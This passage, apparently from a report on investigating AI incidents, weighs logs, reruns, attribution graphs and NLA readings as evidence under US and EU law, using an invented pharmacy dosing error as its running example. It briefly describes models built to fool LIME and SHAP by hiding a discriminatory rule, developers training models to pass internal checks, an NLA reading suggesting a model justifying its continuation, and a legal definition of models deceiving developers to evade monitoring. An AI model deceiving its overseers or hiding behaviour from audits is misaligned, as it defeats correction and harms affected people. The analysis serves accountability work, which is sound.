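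The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. At each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not reliably predict that she would cross the car's path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid reacting to false alarms, and at about 43 mph the car travelled 19 metres in that second.

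The NTSB's statement of probable cause focused on the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone instead of the road. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective supervision of drivers, and the state's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB also found that Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

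Tracing the network might have explained why the classification kept changing. It might have shown, for example, that the training data contained few people pushing bicycles, and Uber could then have collected more. But the trace would not have changed the findings about the discarded movement history, the delay or the driver. Any classifier will sometimes be wrong, so the rest of the system has to keep people safe when that happens. Uber could later test its remedy without an explanation of the original classifications. It ran revised software on the recorded sensor data and found that the software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

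The investigators could work this way because the car had recorded so much. A year before the crash, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka had proposed in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The recorder would continuously log sensor data and relevant internal states, which they considered critical to finding out how and why a robot caused an accident.

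Since investigators can recompute a language model's activations, the pharmacy chain's stock agent would need a recorder mainly for events outside the model, such as tool results and staff approvals. Who holds the recorder also matters. An independent agency reads the data after an air crash, but OpenAI chose the first transcripts that outside investigators received after the Hugging Face incident.

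### Reasons for refusing credit

When a US lender refuses someone credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives that person a right to the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and its official commentary says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be a sufficient reason.

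Lenders usually give these reasons as reason codes, which stand for short standard phrases. In a traditional scorecard, an applicant earns points for each factor and needs a minimum total to pass. The commentary says the lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the two comparisons produce different reasons.

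| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 20 | 45 | 25 | 46 | 26 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 25 | 15 | 40 | 30 |
| Recent credit applications | 15 | 25 | 10 | 43 | 28 |
| Payment history | 60 | 55 | none | 70 | 10 |

If the lender gives two reasons, it would cite card balances and time in the job when comparing the applicant with people who barely passed, but time in the job and recent applications when comparing with all applicants. The lender knows the whole formula and both calculations are correct, but an applicant who wants to know what to fix would get different advice from each.

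The duty to give reasons also applies when a lender uses a complex model. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, wrote that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its algorithm is too opaque to explain. The duty doesn't depend on the circular, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself requires lenders to give reasons.

### When explanation methods disagree

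A complex model may have no points to compare, so researchers developed methods that estimate how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation.

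Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, using an idea from game theory about how to divide a shared reward. It starts from a baseline, adds the inputs one at a time, and averages the effect of each input over every possible order:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [f(earlier inputs and i) − f(earlier inputs)].

Here f is the model's output and φᵢ is the contribution of input i. Ten inputs can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so the software often estimates the average from a sample of these orders.

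Suppose a lender's model deducts 60 points when an applicant has both high card balances and a new job, but nothing for either alone. A method that removes one input at a time attributes 60 points to each problem, because removing either restores all 60. If the method instead starts from a clean application and adds one input at a time, it attributes zero to each. SHAP, with the clean application as its baseline, attributes 30 to each. All three results are correct, but they measure different things. An applicant who wants to know whether paying off the cards would help needs the first result.

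Krishna, Han and colleagues found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that popular explanation methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most to the same prediction. Many of the data scientists they interviewed met this problem in their work, but they had no principled way to resolve it and sometimes relied on the method they preferred.

People can also manipulate these explanations. LIME and one common version of SHAP query the model with altered inputs, many of which look unlike real data, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that applied a discriminatory rule to inputs that looked real and a harmless rule to the rest. One of them classified people in a COMPAS dataset by race, yet the explanations often gave the most weight to irrelevant factors.

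A company may not need such a trick. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers situations in which the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests. The explainer can try several reasonable methods and settings until one produces a convenient result. The recipient will struggle to show that the explanation is wrong, because there is usually no single correct one to compare it with. The lender in the scorecard example could get a convenient explanation just by choosing between two permitted averages.

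### Which problems affect attribution graphs

Attribution graphs avoid part of the manipulation problem. Investigators build a graph from the forward pass on the recorded text, so a developer can't hide a model's bad behavior just by training it to behave well on odd-looking inputs. Investigators can also test a graph by suppressing features, but suppression can put the model in unusual states, and a dishonest developer could in principle train it to behave well in those states too.

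Graphs also depend on which alternative the output is compared with. The features that made "5" more likely than "0" on the pharmacy's label may differ from those that made it more likely than "2". Different methods of finding circuits still often produce different circuits.

When the parties to a dispute have opposed interests, graphs are a bigger problem than LIME. Anyone who can query a lender's model often enough can rerun LIME with other settings. To redo a graph, a critic needs the model's weights and a suitable transcoder. The developer has usually chosen how to train the transcoder, how much of the graph to prune and what to call each feature. In a lawsuit over the infant's overdose, the developer might name a prominent feature "units in the user's question", which would suggest that the technician's wording was to blame. The parents' expert might have named the same feature "teaspoon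 dose".

With the access that satisfied the judges in Anderson's case, the parents' expert could ask the model the technician's question thousands of times, but could not see which other texts activate the disputed feature, or suppress that feature and measure the effect on the "5".

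## What courts, regulators and auditors require

Whether the parents' expert needs that access depends on what the parents must prove. In a US lawsuit over the overdose, they would probably claim negligence, a defective product or both. Neither claim requires them to explain the model's computation, but parts of the investigation would help answer the legal questions.

| Legal question | What the parents might try to show | Most useful evidence |
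|---|---|---|
| Did the product cause the harm? | With the right dose on the label, the infant would not have gone to hospital | Medical records, interviews, logs, reruns |
| Was the product defective? | A safer design, such as a range check, was practical | Design documents, tests of the safer design |
| Could the company have foreseen the harm? | Assistants like this one often mishandle decimals | Published studies, earlier complaints |
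| What did the company know? | Staff had seen tenfold errors and released the model anyway | Test results, internal messages, monitoring alerts |

In civil cases, plaintiffs usually have to show that their account is more likely than not. Reruns produce evidence in nearly that form. In lawsuits over toxic chemicals, some US courts have asked whether exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease. If it did, and if it never prevented the disease, exposure caused more than half of the cases among exposed people:

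share caused = (rate with exposure − rate without exposure) / rate with exposure.

The stock agent's cancellations would pass this test because the recall notice accounted for about 91% of them. A document that raised the rate from 50% to 70% would account for only 29% and would fail, although it clearly had an effect. No court has to use this test for a language model.

The second part of causation is how closely the harm is connected to the defendant's conduct. The developer might argue that the pharmacist's approval broke that connection. This argument is weaker if the developer could foresee that busy staff would sometimes trust a wrong number.

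In many states, plaintiffs can prove a design defect by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. To show this, the parents could run a range check on thousands of past labels and count the errors it catches and the correct doses it blocks. A manufacturing defect is a departure from a product's intended design, so it doesn't fit well when the developer meant to release the weights as they were. It would fit a serving bug like the one that put Thai characters into Claude's English answers.

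The dates of the evidence matter for foreseeability and knowledge. An attribution graph made after the incident can't show what the developer knew before it.

### When a model's "belief" could matter

Some legal claims require intent or knowledge on the part of a person or company. A model is not a legal person, so the parents would gain little by proving that the assistant "knew" the dose was unsafe. The developer would gain little from it either, because since January 2026 a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

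Evidence about what the activations contained could still help show that a safer design was practical. If a probe can detect an unsafe dose just before the model writes it, the parents could argue that the developer should have used one to block the answer. The developer could reply that most alarms would be false if unsafe answers are rare. The parents would probably do better to rely on the range check.

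The same probe could be more damaging if the developer had already been running it, because logged alarms about infant doses would be evidence of what the company knew or should have known, regardless of what the model represented internally.

Readings of a model's internals can also contradict a company's public statements. Anthropic corrected its July account of the cybersecurity incidents. A company that kept repeating a mild explanation after its researchers had found strong evidence against that explanation could face claims that it had misled customers or regulators.

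Developers have a reason not to analyze a model's internals after an incident, because the findings could be used against them in court. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 prevents plaintiffs from using later safety improvements as proof of negligence or a defect, but many US courts do not extend this protection to an investigation of the accident. If a lawyer commissions the analysis in preparation for a lawsuit, it is harder for the other side to obtain. The developer may then be reluctant to publish it, which would prevent other companies from learning from it.

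### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

An investigator who presents white-box findings in a US federal court would normally do so as an expert witness. Rule 702 requires the side calling the expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, it rests on sufficient facts, it comes from reliable methods, and the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case.

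In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for judging whether a method is reliable. Judges can weigh them flexibly, and a method can pass without satisfying all of them.

| Factor | Attribution graph | NLA reading |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Investigators can suppress a feature and compare the result with a prediction | Investigators can check claims about the input, but not directly those about the model's internal state |
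| Error rate | Unknown for explanations of incidents | Unknown for claims about internal states; substantial for claims about input texts |
| Standards for use | No agreed rules for pruning, naming features or setting the strength of an intervention | No agreed number of tokens or repeated readings, and no required controls |
| Peer review and publication | Anthropic published the method itself; other groups have reimplemented it and studied its limits | Anthropic published the method itself; outsiders have tested it less |
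| General acceptance | Many researchers use it, but they disagree about whether such explanations are unique | Researchers disagree about how far to trust the descriptions |

Testing is the criterion the graph meets best. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects of suppressing features broadly matched their graphs, but a judge would also want to know how often investigators using a graph name the wrong cause. An expert's testimony would be stronger if the team had written down a prediction in advance, confirmed it by suppressing the feature, and compared that feature with 99 others. The expert could then testify mainly about the experiment and use the graph only to explain why the team chose that feature.

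An NLA reading would be much harder to defend as proof of what the model recognised. Even if it satisfied Rule 702, a judge could exclude it under Rule 403 if its risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighed its value as evidence. One reading of Mythos 5 included the phrase "building a justification for continuing", which sounds like a confession. Jurors might take the phrase for the model's own words, although another model wrote it. NLAs are easier to justify as a source of ideas. For example, readings about Russian led Anthropic's researchers to faulty examples in the training data. In court, an expert could present those examples and leave out the readings.

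Some state courts use other tests. New York still applies the older *Frye* standard, which requires a method to be generally accepted in its field. An NLA reading would probably fail that test today, and an attribution graph might too.

### Valid in general and valid in this case

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) published a report on forensic methods such as fingerprint comparison. The report distinguished two kinds of validity. A method has foundational validity if studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with a measured error rate. It has validity as applied if the examiner used it properly in the case and did not overstate the result. PCAST linked these to the last two requirements of Rule 702, reliable methods and their reliable application.

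A method can make errors and still have foundational validity. PCAST found fingerprint comparison foundationally valid, but warned that its false-positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another. Judges are free to disregard PCAST's report, and many have admitted methods that PCAST criticised.

Neither attribution graphs nor NLAs have foundational validity in this sense, because nobody has measured how often investigators using them explain an incident wrongly. Researchers could measure this by testing investigators on errors with known causes. For example, they could train 300 adapters, each of which makes the pharmacy's model misstate doses for a different reason, and give them to investigators who don't know the reasons. If the investigators named the wrong cause 6 times, the error rate would be 2%, with a 95% upper limit of about 4%. The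 true rate for real incidents could be higher, since planted causes may be easier to find. The NLA tests on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a known flaw took a similar approach but used only one model.

The pharmacy's investigators could also misuse a sound method. They would have to show that they had the right text and weights, and that their transcoder suited any adapter the provider had added. They would then have to describe the result accurately. An expert would overstate the evidence by testifying that the graph fully explained a feature if error terms supplied much of that feature's value, even if such graphs were generally reliable.

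An expert who intervenes on the recorded text depends less on general studies, because the intervention measures an effect in the case itself. The expert would still need evidence that suppression doesn't usually create effects of its own.

### The proposed rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 applies when a testifying expert relies on AI, but it doesn't clearly apply when a technician types in a question, prints the answer and brings it to court. The committee that drafts evidence rules for the US federal courts therefore proposed Rule 707, which would hold such evidence to the same standards.

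After mixed public comments, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided in May not to advance proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The committee wrote a narrower draft that covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything "machine-generated", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

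The rule's prospects have not clearly improved since. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI rulemaking project.

The committee's explanatory note to the new draft is still a good guide to what a judge might want to know about any AI tool. It covers whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, which records the system keeps and deletes, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing side have access. An NLA that only its developer can run would do badly on access.

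Under the same note, a court should usually find an AI process unreliable if nobody can explain how it reached its result. The side offering the evidence could overcome this by showing how the system was trained and that it has a low error rate. NLAs could run into this problem because the verbalizer is itself a language model, and nobody can fully explain why it chose a particular word. Investigators who used an NLA as evidence about another model would therefore need an error rate for the verbalizer.

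The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from reporting what someone else told them, to statements by AI, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). The rule would probably not exclude the "5 mL" on the label, because the parents would present it as the cause of the harm and not as a true statement about the dose. It could exclude the assistant's later answer to an investigator, such as "I overlooked the leaflet", which would be sensible because models are poor at naming what influenced them.

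Furman's committee doubts that the current hearsay rule applies, because the rule is meant to allow cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Investigators can ask a language model further questions, but a small change in wording can change its answers.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies before anyone sues, but some of the most relevant ones do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The dates below follow the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

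| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
| 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must track and report serious incidents | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
| 73 | Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents | August 2, 2026 |
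| 86 | Deployers must explain certain decisions to the people affected | August 2, 2026 |

Articles 73 and 86 will probably have little effect before December 2027, despite their earlier dates, because both cover only high-risk systems and the Omnibus also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The pharmacy's assistant would probably count as high-risk only if it qualified as a medical device that needs outside assessment, and the rules for those devices start in August 2028.

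Article 12 concerns the logging of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. Related articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months, which would have covered the three months of activity in OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face incident. A company could comply with these articles without storing any of the model's activations.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act generally gives providers up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 after a death. Providers must also investigate, but they must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. For a language model, this is a good reason to preserve the weights, the system prompt and the serving software before fixing anything.

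Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer must provide the explanation. Here that is the pharmacy chain, which may have no access to the weights. The right covers only systems used for listed purposes, such as credit scoring and recruitment. Ordinary dosing advice isn't on the list, so the parents probably couldn't use Article 86 even after the postponed rules apply.

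For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest to requiring an explanation of one output. Commitment 9 includes a root cause analysis describing the outputs that led to an incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguard failures. Digital Policy Alert reports that the Commission published a matching template in November 2025. A provider could complete the template using logs, edits and reruns. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies more candid.

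Lawyers disagree about when the reporting duty applies. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that OpenAI had to report that incident. One reason for the difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which is when all four of Anthropic's incidents occurred. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has still questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

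None of these duties requires a company to produce an attribution graph, an NLA reading or any other account of a model's internals. The Commission has the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself and can request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. It could try to use that power to obtain white-box access, but it would then need people who can analyze the model's internals.

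Auditors have little official guidance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) notes that only one of the planned European standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, has been published. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. An auditor can check whether a company kept its records, chose its tests in advance and reported every result, but has no official benchmark for judging whether an explanation is accurate.

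### What European courts can order

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives some people a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on one such request in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment, and the customer asked how the assessment worked.

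The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides what the customer may see.

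The court's suggestion resembles changing one element of a prompt and running the model again. An attribution graph would probably be a poor explanation, because most customers would find it as hard to follow as a formula. But the ruling also concerns the procedure the company actually applied, so a plausible general account of credit scoring would not be enough. A company could use internal tests to check its explanation and then give the customer only the plain-language result.

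This right covers decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The infant's label probably falls outside it because a pharmacist approved the label, unless that approval was a formality. In an earlier case about a German credit agency, the court treated the agency's credit score itself as the decision because lenders relied on it so heavily.

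The EU's new Product Liability Directive would help the parents more. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive helps in two ways.

One is disclosure. Once the parents have presented enough evidence to make their claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and to present it in an understandable form. The parents could ask for logs and test results, and perhaps for any white-box analysis the developer has already done. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

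The other is a presumption for complex cases. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the parents to prove a defect or a causal link, but they show that it is likely, the court must presume it. The directive's introductory text gives the example of a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system.

So the parents may not need to explain the model, but the developer may want to explain it to rebut the presumption. For instance, the developer could use a graph to argue that unusual wording in the technician's question caused the error. To stop the developer from picking a convenient explanation, a court could let the parents' expert choose the tests.

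### Incident reports in California and New York

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a short, plain description. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, sets a general reporting limit of 72 hours.

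Neither law requires evidence from a model's internals, and the deadlines would make such evidence hard to provide unless the developer had already built the tools. Early reports will therefore usually rely on logs and perhaps some reruns. The infant's overdose probably wouldn't be reportable under either law, since both focus on much larger dangers.

One part of California's definition could make internal evidence relevant. An incident can qualify if a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. A transcript can show that a model made a false statement, but to judge whether the statement was deceptive, investigators might also want to know whether the model had the correct information. Controlled readings of the activations could help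 with that, but a developer shouldn't wait for them before reporting.

### What plaintiffs in chatbot cases have sought

The best-known US lawsuits over chatbots concern suicides and other serious harm, and their evidence comes mainly from conversations and company records. The parents of a 16-year-old filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in California in August 2025. Their complaint quotes months of conversations with ChatGPT. It alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of the teenager's messages for self-harm content, and that the company shortened its safety testing to release GPT-4o sooner. The parents later alleged that OpenAI had also relaxed its rules for conversations about self-harm.

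These allegations concern what the company knew and how it designed the product. The flagged messages matter because they show what OpenAI's software detected during the conversations. Logged alarms from a probe that reads a model's activations could be used in the same way, and lawyers may start asking for them as developers use such probes more.

Plaintiffs have sometimes struggled to get even the text of conversations with a model. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, said in its lawsuit that OpenAI had refused to provide the complete chat history. But in a copyright case brought by news publishers, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations.

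In May 2025, a federal judge allowed product liability claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about the death of a 14-year-old in Florida. The claims concerned the app's design, so the judge did not need to know how the model had computed any particular message. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

No court appears to have ruled on whether an attribution graph or an NLA reading is admissible. The first dispute may well be about disclosure, with plaintiffs asking for white-box analysis that a developer has already mentioned in public.

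### A graded finding for the pharmacy

Because courts and regulators need different things, the pharmacy's investigators should state separately how strongly their evidence supports each claim. The results in the example below are invented. The leaflet includes a line about a 5 mL measuring spoon supplied with the medicine.

| Grade | Finding | Evidence the grade needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | The recorded model wrote "5 mL" in 95 of 100 reruns | The exact tokens, weights and settings, and enough reruns to estimate a rate |
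| Caused by this input | Replacing the line about the spoon cut this to 4 in 100 | A neutral replacement, everything else unchanged, and fresh reruns to confirm the result |
| Represented internally | Just before the digit, the activations contained information associated with teaspoon doses | Readings from at least two methods that do not appear for similar questions the model answers correctly |
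| Computed this way | A teaspoon feature supplied about 1.4 of the 3 points by which "5" led "0" | A prediction made in advance, suppression of the feature, comparison features and a check for backup components |
| Learned from this training | Not established | Training records and, ideally, models trained with and without the suspected texts |

The parents could use the first two grades without any white-box evidence. The reruns show that the overdose wasn't a rare result of random sampling. The edit lowered the overdose rate by 91 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. By the formula from the toxic chemical cases, the line about the spoon caused about 96% of the overdoses. The parents' expert could repeat both experiments through the provider's ordinary service if the same version of the model was still available. That would make the findings easier to defend under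 Rule 702 than anything in the next two rows.

The wording of the third grade is deliberately narrow. If readings about danger appeared just as often for medicines with a correct dose of 5 mL, the report should state only that the investigators found no evidence that the model had represented this dose as unsafe. The methods could have missed such a representation, so the report should not claim that there was none.

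For the fourth grade, the report should describe the feature as a partial cause and the rest of the gap as unexplained. A judge may not need to know this, but the developer does if it plans to fix the model by changing that feature.

The fifth grade usually requires the developer's cooperation. Finding thousands of training texts that mention 5 mL spoons would make the explanation plausible. To establish it, the developer could train one copy of the model with those texts and one without them, then compare how often each makes the error.

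Strong evidence for one claim is no reason to raise the grade of another. Investigators can show that the line about the spoon caused the overdose without knowing what the model represented. They can also show that a feature affected the digit even if they have misnamed the feature.

The chain can remove lines about spoons from every leaflet once it has the second grade. The fourth grade would be more useful if the assistant then made a tenfold error with a leaflet that never mentioned a spoon. If suppressing the same feature also reduced that error, the chain would have reason to recheck labels for every liquid medicine.
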